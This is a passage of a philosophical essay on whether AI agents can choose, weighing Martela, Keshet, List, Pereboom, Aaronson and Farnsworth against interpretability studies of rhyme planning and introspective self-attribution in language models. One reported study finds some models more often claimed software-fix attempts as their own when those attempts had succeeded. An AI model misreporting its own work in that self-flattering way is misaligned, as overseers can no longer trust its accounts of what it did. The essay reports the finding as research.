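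According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela applies three conditions for free will to Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's uncrewed aircraft. He concludes that both meet all three. In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he explained that having alternatives means having internal processes, such as deliberation and foresight, that make several options available, rather than escaping causality.

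Voyager is better evidence than the fictional drone, whose abilities are whatever its inventor gives it. It also makes a stronger case than List's chess computer, because it seems impossible in practice to predict what an agent like Voyager will do next without asking what it is trying to achieve. List calls Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own, but he does not claim that current systems have free will. He avoids the phrase "functional free will" because it suggests a lesser kind.

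Martela and Keshet disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Martela accepts that free will is not enough for moral responsibility, and Keshet could accept that treating Voyager as a planner helps us predict it. Keshet replies to Dennett that such predictions reflect how we model a system, not what it is. They disagree in practice because Martela thinks responsibility may move from developers to AI agents, whereas Keshet thinks it stays with the people who build and use them. Martela's three conditions for free will don't support that shift, because he accepts that responsibility requires more than free will.

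Martela and Keshet both rely on claims about what happens inside a model. Martela says that language model agents really have internal processes like foresight, and Keshet says that a model neither evaluates alternatives nor treats its output as its own. Researchers have tested some of these claims.

### Planning a rhyme

A model completing a rhyming couplet could write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, which *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls improvisation, or it could settle on the rhyme first and write the line to reach it, which the paper calls planning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic investigated which of these its model Claude 3.5 Haiku does. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They took the most probable token at each step,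 so the result did not depend on a random draw.

The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of activity in the network that track particular concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed too, since "like a starving" does not fit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, perhaps because they failed to detect some with their tools or because the model does not always plan.

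Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word (*forward planning*) and shapes the words in between so that the later word fits (*backward planning*). Being able to predict the later word from the network's activity is not enough, since researchers could do the same with a program that always outputs the same word.

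Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a", because the word that would follow was "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and did worse when the researchers switched off the features that represented the upcoming word.

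When writing couplets, the larger Qwen models planned the rhyme in advance but hardly planned the words leading up to it. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for rhymes without an intervention. But the rest of the new line did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. *What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Its interventions altered both the rhyme and the words before it. The methods differ, so it is not yet clear how much small models plan.

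The result for Claude counts against the view that a model only finds the most likely next word and takes no account of where the sentence is going. It also gives some support to what Martela says about foresight, because Claude had two candidate endings active at once and one of them then shaped the line. But the experiment does not show that Claude compared them as better and worse, as McCarthy's theory of choice requires. Claude may have used "rabbit" just because the word "carrot" had made it more active.

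### Recognising an inserted word

Keshet says that producing an output involves no reference by the model to itself and no ownership. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes an experiment, first published by Anthropic in 2025, that bears on this. It went roughly as follows:

1. The model read a sentence, and the researcher asked what word came to mind.
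2. The researcher put a random word, such as "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it.
3. The researcher asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. It typically replied that it was an accident.
4. In another run, the researcher also inserted the activity pattern for "bread" into the network at the point where it was reading the sentence, before the reply. The model now often replied that it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason.

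Lindsey ran this experiment on 50 sentence-word pairs. Inserting the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, and neither did inserting the pattern for "bread" after the reply. So the model's answer depends partly on what its network was doing before the word appeared, not just on whether "bread" looks odd when it rereads the conversation. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

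In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might insert a "thought" into its network and asked whether it noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 noticed the insertion and named the concept in about 20% of trials. When he inserted nothing, none of the publicly released models reported a thought in 100 trials. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. He used few prompts, and nobody inserts patterns into a model's network in normal use. The reports also contain details, such as how the thought felt, that the experiment could not check.

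G. and Lindsey investigated how a model detects that someone else wrote the start of its reply. In one test, they asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food, started its reply with "Haggis is", and then asked it whether someone else had written those words. Across five subject areas, it gave probabilities of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone had. They then replaced what the network had stored while reading the request with what it would have stored if the user had asked about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The model therefore seems to compare its reply with a stored record of what it was going to write about. It makes this comparison only when it has to judge who wrote the opening.

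Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more ordinary situations. They collected minor preferences that a model expressed consistently across seven wordings of the same question, such as preferring indie games to blockbusters. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite preference into the model's replies. When asked afterwards whether any of its text was someone else's, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on the method, and never attributed its own text to someone else. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

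Models are much less reliable at recognizing their own work on longer tasks. Wang and colleagues showed several models records of attempts to fix software. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim an attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 said that nearly none of the attempts were its own, even though it had made some of them, and it rejected most of its own successful ones. Opus 4.5 sometimes relied on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added, and removing them changed the results considerably. All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the results may be out of date.

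### Commitment and meaning

The experiments with inserted words are good evidence that models have at least some ability to attribute outputs to themselves. Whether Opus 4.1 treats "bread" as its own word depends on whether its network was already representing bread, which is a simple form of what Keshet says is missing. But this ability often fails, and an experimenter can easily fool the model.

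Commitment also takes more than recognising what one has written, since people can recognise a remark as theirs and take it back. Wang and colleagues found that recognition and commitment can occur separately in models too. When they wrote the start of Opus 4.5's answer, in 28% of cases the model went along with the opinion in the inserted text but later identified the text as foreign. With other methods, it more often returned to its own preference without noticing the insertion. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models noticed an insertion, while a mismatch with their preferences mainly affected whether they resisted it.

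Resistance is closer to commitment, because the model returns to a view it expresses consistently. But a thermostat also returns a room to its set temperature after someone opens a window. In Keshet's own example, commitment also requires the ability to reconcile conflicting answers. He imagines a model that says in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another justifies breaking them, and he thinks it cannot reconcile the two. Researchers could test whether a model has this ability by showing it both answers and seeing whether it settles on a position and keeps to it in later cases.

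It is much harder to see how an experiment could test for intrinsic intentionality. Researchers can find a feature that becomes active for rabbits and show that it affects what the model writes. Keshet can reply that the feature is about rabbits only because the researchers interpret it that way. He could give the same reply if the model could also recognise rabbits in photographs and correct its own mistakes about them. His evidence that current models lack real contact with the world includes their tendency to describe things that are not in an image. This evidence has a similar problem, because people misperceive things too, and an error about an image seems to require a state that is about the image.

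Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may be entirely physical but does not say what physical difference would establish it. Dennett would deny that there is any further fact to establish, whereas Strawson would say intrinsic intentionality depends on whether the model has experiences. Lindsey says his experiments do not address whether the model has experiences, so they cannot help decide between these views.

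A model may still choose in a more modest sense. Suppose an agent built on a language model has to book a train to a noon meeting. It finds one that arrives at 11:30 and a cheaper one that arrives at 12:15, writes out what each would mean for the meeting, and books the first. If the meeting had been at one o'clock, it would have booked the cheaper one. The random draws affect how the agent words its notes and might determine which trains it thinks of checking, as chance does in two-stage models of free will. But the comparison determines which ticket it buys. If a separate program had instead picked the train that came up most often in a hundred sampled answers, the selection would not have been the model's own.

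On McCarthy's account, the agent chooses even at temperature 0 and even if the meeting doesn't matter to it. When a model completes "For lunch I'll have" with "salad" because the random draw was 0.70, it may not have considered what either word would lead to. If it didn't, there is much less reason to say that it chose.

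## What the answer for machines implies about humans

An AI agent that compares two trains and books the one that arrives on time follows fixed rules and makes a few random draws. If that means it cannot choose, people may be unable to choose either, because natural laws and perhaps chance seem to drive everything in their brains. So at least one of these four claims must be false: humans have minds, anything with a mind can choose, humans are wholly driven by prior causes and chance, and nothing wholly driven by prior causes and chance can choose.

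### Four ways out

Strawson can deny that everything with a mind can choose, since he thinks a mind requires only experience and most thinking just happens to us. Free will sceptics such as Pereboom believe that people have minds but lack free will. According to Caruso's (2014) summary of Pereboom's book *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, the free will Pereboom denies is the control people would need in order to deserve blame or praise simply for what they did, and not because blaming or praising them has good effects. Pereboom accepts that people deliberate rationally. If acting on the result of deliberation is enough for choosing, he can agree that people choose and instead deny that causes and chance exclude choice.

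Compatibilists also deny this, and so does Kane. On his theory, ordinary causes and chance together can produce a free choice, but a history of causes without any chance cannot.

Agent-causal libertarians deny that prior causes and chance produce everything humans do, because they count the person as a further cause.

Almost nobody denies that humans have minds. One can doubt that beliefs and desires are more than a useful way of predicting what people do, but it is much harder to doubt that pain feels like something.

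It is hard to find a single meaning of "choose" that makes it plausible both that every mind can choose and that deterministic or random systems cannot. If choosing only means comparing options and acting on the result, a thermostat that forecasts temperatures can choose, so being deterministic or random does not rule out choice. If choosing means acting in a way that deserves blame, being deterministic or random may well rule it out, but dogs and babies have minds and deserve no blame. Steward's idea of settling, which she thinks determinism rules out, lies between these two meanings. But a being that could only feel would settle nothing, so her idea does not support the claim that every mind can choose.

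### The parity argument

Someone who doubts that a computer could have a mind might argue like this:

1. Fixed rules, perhaps with some chance, produce everything the computer does.
2. Nothing that rules and chance wholly drive can choose.
3. Whatever has a mind can choose.
4. So the computer has no mind.

If we replace the computer with a human and the fixed rules with the laws of nature, the same argument implies that humans have no minds either. Anyone who uses the argument against computers therefore has to accept it for humans, deny that human behavior results entirely from causes and chance, or name some other difference that matters. The argument allows for chance, so it applies however much of the variability in brains is truly undetermined.

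List similarly argues that if free will required a little person inside the head or a power to override the laws of nature, neither AI systems nor humans would be likely to have it. He therefore applies the same three conditions to both. He also applies them to corporations, and thinks suitably organised ones arguably meet them.

Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, also treat animals and machines alike. They define free will as the ability to violate physics, so nothing has it. They define the *exercise* of free will as choosing between options, which any animal or machine with the kind of brain they describe can do. They add that such a machine can rightly claim to have free will while it is evaluating its options, before it commits to one. That claim can be true only if "free will" no longer means violating physics.

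Some people would say that the relevant difference between humans and machines is an immortal soul. As Proudfoot recounts, Turing replied in 1950 that this objection limits God's power, since God could give a soul to an elephant. By the same reasoning, God could give one to a computer. Proudfoot thinks the reply was rhetorical and does not show that Turing believed in souls. Even so, anyone who raises the objection needs a further reason to think that God would give souls only to humans.

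An argument that computers have no minds because they cannot choose would be circular if it relied on the claim that consciousness is what lets humans choose and that computers lack it. That claim already assumes that computers have no minds in the experiential sense, which is the conclusion the argument is meant to support.

The parity argument does not show that any computer has a mind. Even if a computer could choose, it might lack a mind because it has no experiences or because its words mean nothing to it.

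### What having a mind proves

If engineers built a machine that felt pain but could not choose anything, not even what to think about, people could no longer argue that they must have free will because they think and feel.

If a machine had a mind but could not choose, it would not follow that humans lack free will, just as swallows can fly even though penguins, which are also birds, cannot. To reach a conclusion about humans, we would have to show that whatever stops the machine from choosing also stops us. If the machine cannot choose because nothing in it compares options, that reason does not apply to people, who do compare options. If it cannot choose because it is determined, and people are determined too, then people cannot choose either. But that argument would work just as well with a stone in place of the machine, so it does not depend on the machine having a mind.

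To treat having a mind as evidence of free will, we would need to know that things with minds are more likely to have it. We know that birds are more likely than other animals to be able to fly because we have watched many birds. But the only minds that nearly everyone accepts belong to humans and other animals, and whether they have free will is the question at issue. Watching them would not help if free will left no trace in behaviour, as one of Turing's two ways out allows. The case for human free will therefore has to rest on something else, such as how people weigh reasons and whether their intentions affect what they do.

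### Design by someone else

Perhaps the relevant difference is that people design computers. If a programmer gave a program its goals and rules, the program's choices may seem to be the programmer's. Philosophers have tested this idea on imaginary humans, usually to argue against compatibilism. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) surveys these arguments.

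Pereboom's four-case argument, which he first published in 1995, is about Professor Plum, who decides to kill White for selfish reasons. In every case Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions, such as being able to respond to reasons. The cases differ in where his selfishness comes from:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason. This makes his reasoning so selfish that he is certain to decide to kill White, which he would not otherwise have done.
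2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum early on to reason selfishly, knowing that he would make this decision.
3. The community that raised Plum trained him to be selfish, with the same result.
4. Nobody manipulated Plum. He became selfish in an ordinary deterministic world, and past causes make his decision certain.

Plum does not seem responsible in the first case. Pereboom argues that there is no relevant difference between each case and the next, so Plum is not responsible in the fourth either. Demetriou explains in *The Soft-line Solution* why this threatens every form of compatibilism. If Plum lacks control because the neuroscientists causally determine what he thinks and does, then everyone in a deterministic world lacks control, because something also causally determines what they think and do.

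In Mele's zygote argument, no one interferes with the person during his life. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, so she creates a zygote in a woman, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Many people think that Ernie is not responsible for what he does, but he seems to differ from other people in that universe only in that someone planned his life.

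The **hard-line reply** is that the manipulated person *is* responsible. Frankfurt took this view because he thought responsibility depends only on what goes on in the person's mind around the time of the action. Michael McKenna makes the reply easier to accept by running Pereboom's argument backwards. He starts with the fourth case and argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible there. If the cases do not differ in any relevant way, that person should be equally undecided about the first. McKenna also points to real people who change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, as some new parents and religious converts say they have.

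Perhaps we excuse Plum only because we blame the neuroscientists instead. De Marco and Cyr test this with a case without a manipulator. Natalie is very gentle until an electromagnetic storm passes over her house one night and changes her values. She wakes up, thinks about whether to kill her neighbour, and does it. If we excuse Natalie, it can't be because we blame someone else.

Another reply, the **soft line**, is that manipulated people are not responsible but ordinary determined people are different. For example, the button bypasses Plum's ability to form and revise his values. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, goes further, arguing that Plum is not exercising intentional agency at all, because another agent's activity has become part of the process that produces his behaviour. Ordinary deterministic causes do not have this effect.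 Pereboom weakened his argument in 2014 in response to Demetriou, although Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, thinks he did not need to. The soft line is less convincing about Ernie, because Diana finished her work before he had any abilities to bypass.

Manipulation can be a problem for libertarians too. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, who wakes up with implanted values and considers killing one of her twin neighbours. Until she decides, it is undetermined whether she will kill the first twin, kill the second or fall unconscious. She kills the first, and if she is not responsible, the reason cannot be that her action was determined. It is harder to construct a case like Ernie's in which the designed person has the alternatives libertarians require but still does not seem responsible.

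All these stories assume that the manipulated people have minds. Ernie also considers what to do and decides, so he seems to choose even if he deserves no blame. Being designed by someone else therefore seems to affect responsibility more than choice, and does not seem to affect whether something has a mind. It also does not separate humans from machines, because Ernie is a human who was designed.

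A developer who trains a language model and then leaves it to work is a little like Diana, except that Diana knows exactly what Ernie will do and the developer does not know what the model will do. Researchers who insert the pattern for "rabbit" while a model is writing a poem are more like the neuroscientists with the button. If Buckareff is right, the model does not choose that rhyme, but this is no reason to deny that it chooses others. A program could even arise without a designer, if a storm like Natalie's scrambled a computer's memory in the right way. It would be strange if that program could choose but an identical one written by an engineer could not.

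### Copying and prediction

Anyone with access to an ordinary computer program can copy it and run the copy to find out what the original will do. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) asks whether the laws of physics prevent anyone from doing the same to a brain. He is sceptical of his own theory and claims only that it is no crazier than the alternatives and that scientific findings could refute it.

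Aaronson thinks that free will requires what he calls *Knightian freedom*, after the economist Frank Knight. Roughly, a system has this freedom if no outside observer, using any technology that physics allows, could work out even the *probabilities* of what it will do without destroying the system. A radioactive atom does not have it, because physics gives exact probabilities for its decay. As a comparison, Aaronson notes that almost everyone would give a probability of a half that the last digit of the Dow Jones share index will be even three weeks from now, but there is no agreed probability that humans will make contact with an alien civilisation within 500 years.

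He therefore rejects Kane's use of quantum chance. He imagines a robot that gets random numbers from decaying atomic nuclei. He thinks that if someone replaced the nuclei with a pseudo-random simulation, nobody would seriously say the robot had lost its free will. The comparison of Anna and Beth, who differed only in whether their brains used true chance, supports the same conclusion.

**Why some things cannot be copied.** The simplest quantum system is a *qubit*. Its state is a combination of two basic states, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are numbers. Suppose a machine can copy both basic states, turning |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, which means that the machine must turn a combination of the two into the same combination of their results:

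α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

But two copies of the original qubit would be in this state:

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

These can match only if α or β is 0. So no machine can copy every possible qubit, a result known as the *no-cloning theorem*. Measuring the qubit first would not help, because a measurement gives one bit of information about α and β and loses the rest.

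**Freebits.** If we know how someone prepared a qubit, we can prepare another in the same way. Aaronson therefore needs *freebits*, which are qubits whose history goes back to the beginning of the universe without passing through any large object that an observer could have measured to find the probabilities. Light from a laser does not qualify, because an observer could measure the laser. Radiation left over from the early universe might carry freebits to us, but Aaronson sees problems with this. For example, it seems odd that someone shielded from the radiation deep in a mine would lose their freedom.

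A freebit could affect a decision if a single photon moved a few molecules near an ion channel and so made a neuron fire. We do not know whether freebits exist. If researchers could trace every qubit back to something measurable, they would refute the theory.

The theory also leads to an unusual reply to the Consequence Argument. Aaronson accepts that we cannot alter large-scale facts about the past, such as whether a dinosaur kicked a particular stone. But because the basic laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, he suggests that a choice today could explain the earlier state of a freebit, provided that this state had no other effects. On this view, humans are not wholly the product of *prior* causes and chance, even though they have no special power of agent causation.

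Aaronson considers one objection especially serious. Suppose a deterministic AI can converse as well as a person, and it breaks ties between equally good options using the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room. If those movements depend on freebits, the AI has Knightian freedom while the gerbil is connected and loses it when someone unplugs the sensors. It seems absurd that the AI's freedom could depend on a gerbil.

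Aaronson replies that we can disconnect the gerbil without changing the program, so we should think of the gerbil as part of the AI's surroundings. In a brain, the unpredictable part may be inseparable from the part that thinks. A scan fine enough to record everything relevant to thinking might disturb the quantum states it was meant to record.

But suppose engineers mixed the gerbil's movements into every step of the AI's calculations, so that nobody could remove them without ruining the program. The AI would be harder to copy, but it would not compare its options any better. Aaronson finds it hard to see why we would still attribute free will to something if an outsider could fully predict its behaviour in practice, since we would then understand how it works. However, understanding how someone reached a decision does not show that they didn't make one.

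So Knightian freedom does not seem necessary for choice, and Aaronson does not claim that it would make anything conscious. It may matter more for what we lose when a mind is destroyed. Aaronson argues that deleting one of several copies of a simulated brain would be at worst like damaging property, but deleting the last copy would be like murder. If nobody can copy a human brain, killing a person always destroys the only copy.

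*Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?* (2021) outlines an experiment on building machines that are free and conscious. By Aaronson's standard, a quantum processor would not be enough to give a machine Knightian freedom if engineers knew how they had prepared its qubits, because they could prepare them the same way again. But if freebits can reach a brain, there is no obvious reason they could not reach a machine that amplifies them.

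### Making oneself

In *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, Farnsworth (2017) argues that a free agent must be a *Kantian whole*. The name comes from Kant's idea of an organised being, whose parts exist by means of one another. A bacterium is the standard example, because its parts build and maintain the cell and could not exist without it. In a simple chemical version, molecule A speeds up the reaction that makes B, and B speeds up the reaction that makes A. Given raw materials from outside, the system makes all its own parts.

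A Mars rover is not a Kantian whole, although it can drive around by itself. People gathered its materials, built it and programmed its goals, so Farnsworth regards it as an extension of them, like a sophisticated hammer. He thinks the rover and its design team together seem to meet the requirement.

Being a Kantian whole is not enough for free will. Farnsworth also requires the agent to do the following:

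- use an internal model of itself to predict what would follow from its possible responses
- choose among these by a goal that it generates internally
- for "deep" free will, have at least two levels of goals, so that it can choose a goal in the light of a higher one

A bacterium that swims until it finds enough sugar has one level. It would have two if it could also change what counts as enough according to a plan of its own. Farnsworth thinks that most or all vertebrates probably have at least two, and that free will does not seem to require consciousness.

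The levels have to end somewhere, and in animals evolution supplies the highest goal. Farnsworth therefore accepts part of what Strawson calls the Basic Argument. People act as they do because of the way they are, so they could be ultimately responsible for their actions only if they were also responsible for the way they are. That would require an earlier choice, which would depend on the way they were then, and so on without end. Farnsworth concludes that nobody has ultimate free will but that some agents have more levels of it than others.

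Farnsworth also thinks that a Kantian whole's boundary frees the whole from the determinism of its surroundings, because receptors turn physical causes into signals that the organism can respond to in different ways. But receptors are physical too, and if the laws of nature determine how a receptor reacts to sugar and how the cell reacts to the receptor, they determine what the cell does. A rover's camera also turns physical causes into signals. To show that agents have alternatives, Farnsworth relies on List's distinction between physical and psychological levels, which could also apply to machines.

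Farnsworth's requirement is more relevant to choice than Aaronson's, because a chooser has to make the selection itself, and a tool may only be carrying out its user's decision. But an agent does not obviously need to build its own body for a selection to be its own. If a rover works out where two routes lead and takes the safer one, it seems natural to say that the rover chose the route, even though its designers chose the mission. The rover did not choose its highest goal, but animals did not choose theirs either.

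Self-making may have more to do with the mind. If enactive theories are right, a rover has no mind because it does not maintain itself. But an oak tree maintains itself, so self-making does not seem to be enough for a mind or for choice.

Farnsworth allows that a synthetic robot might one day have free will. It would have to assemble itself from simple materials and grow its own computer, which would be harder than the computing itself. The mathematician John von Neumann described programs that can reproduce, but a person still has to write the first copy, and the programs cannot assemble the materials for a body. The laws of nature would govern a self-making robot's chemistry just as they govern a rover's circuits. So anyone who thinks self-making would allow the robot to choose must accept that something wholly driven by causes and chance can choose.
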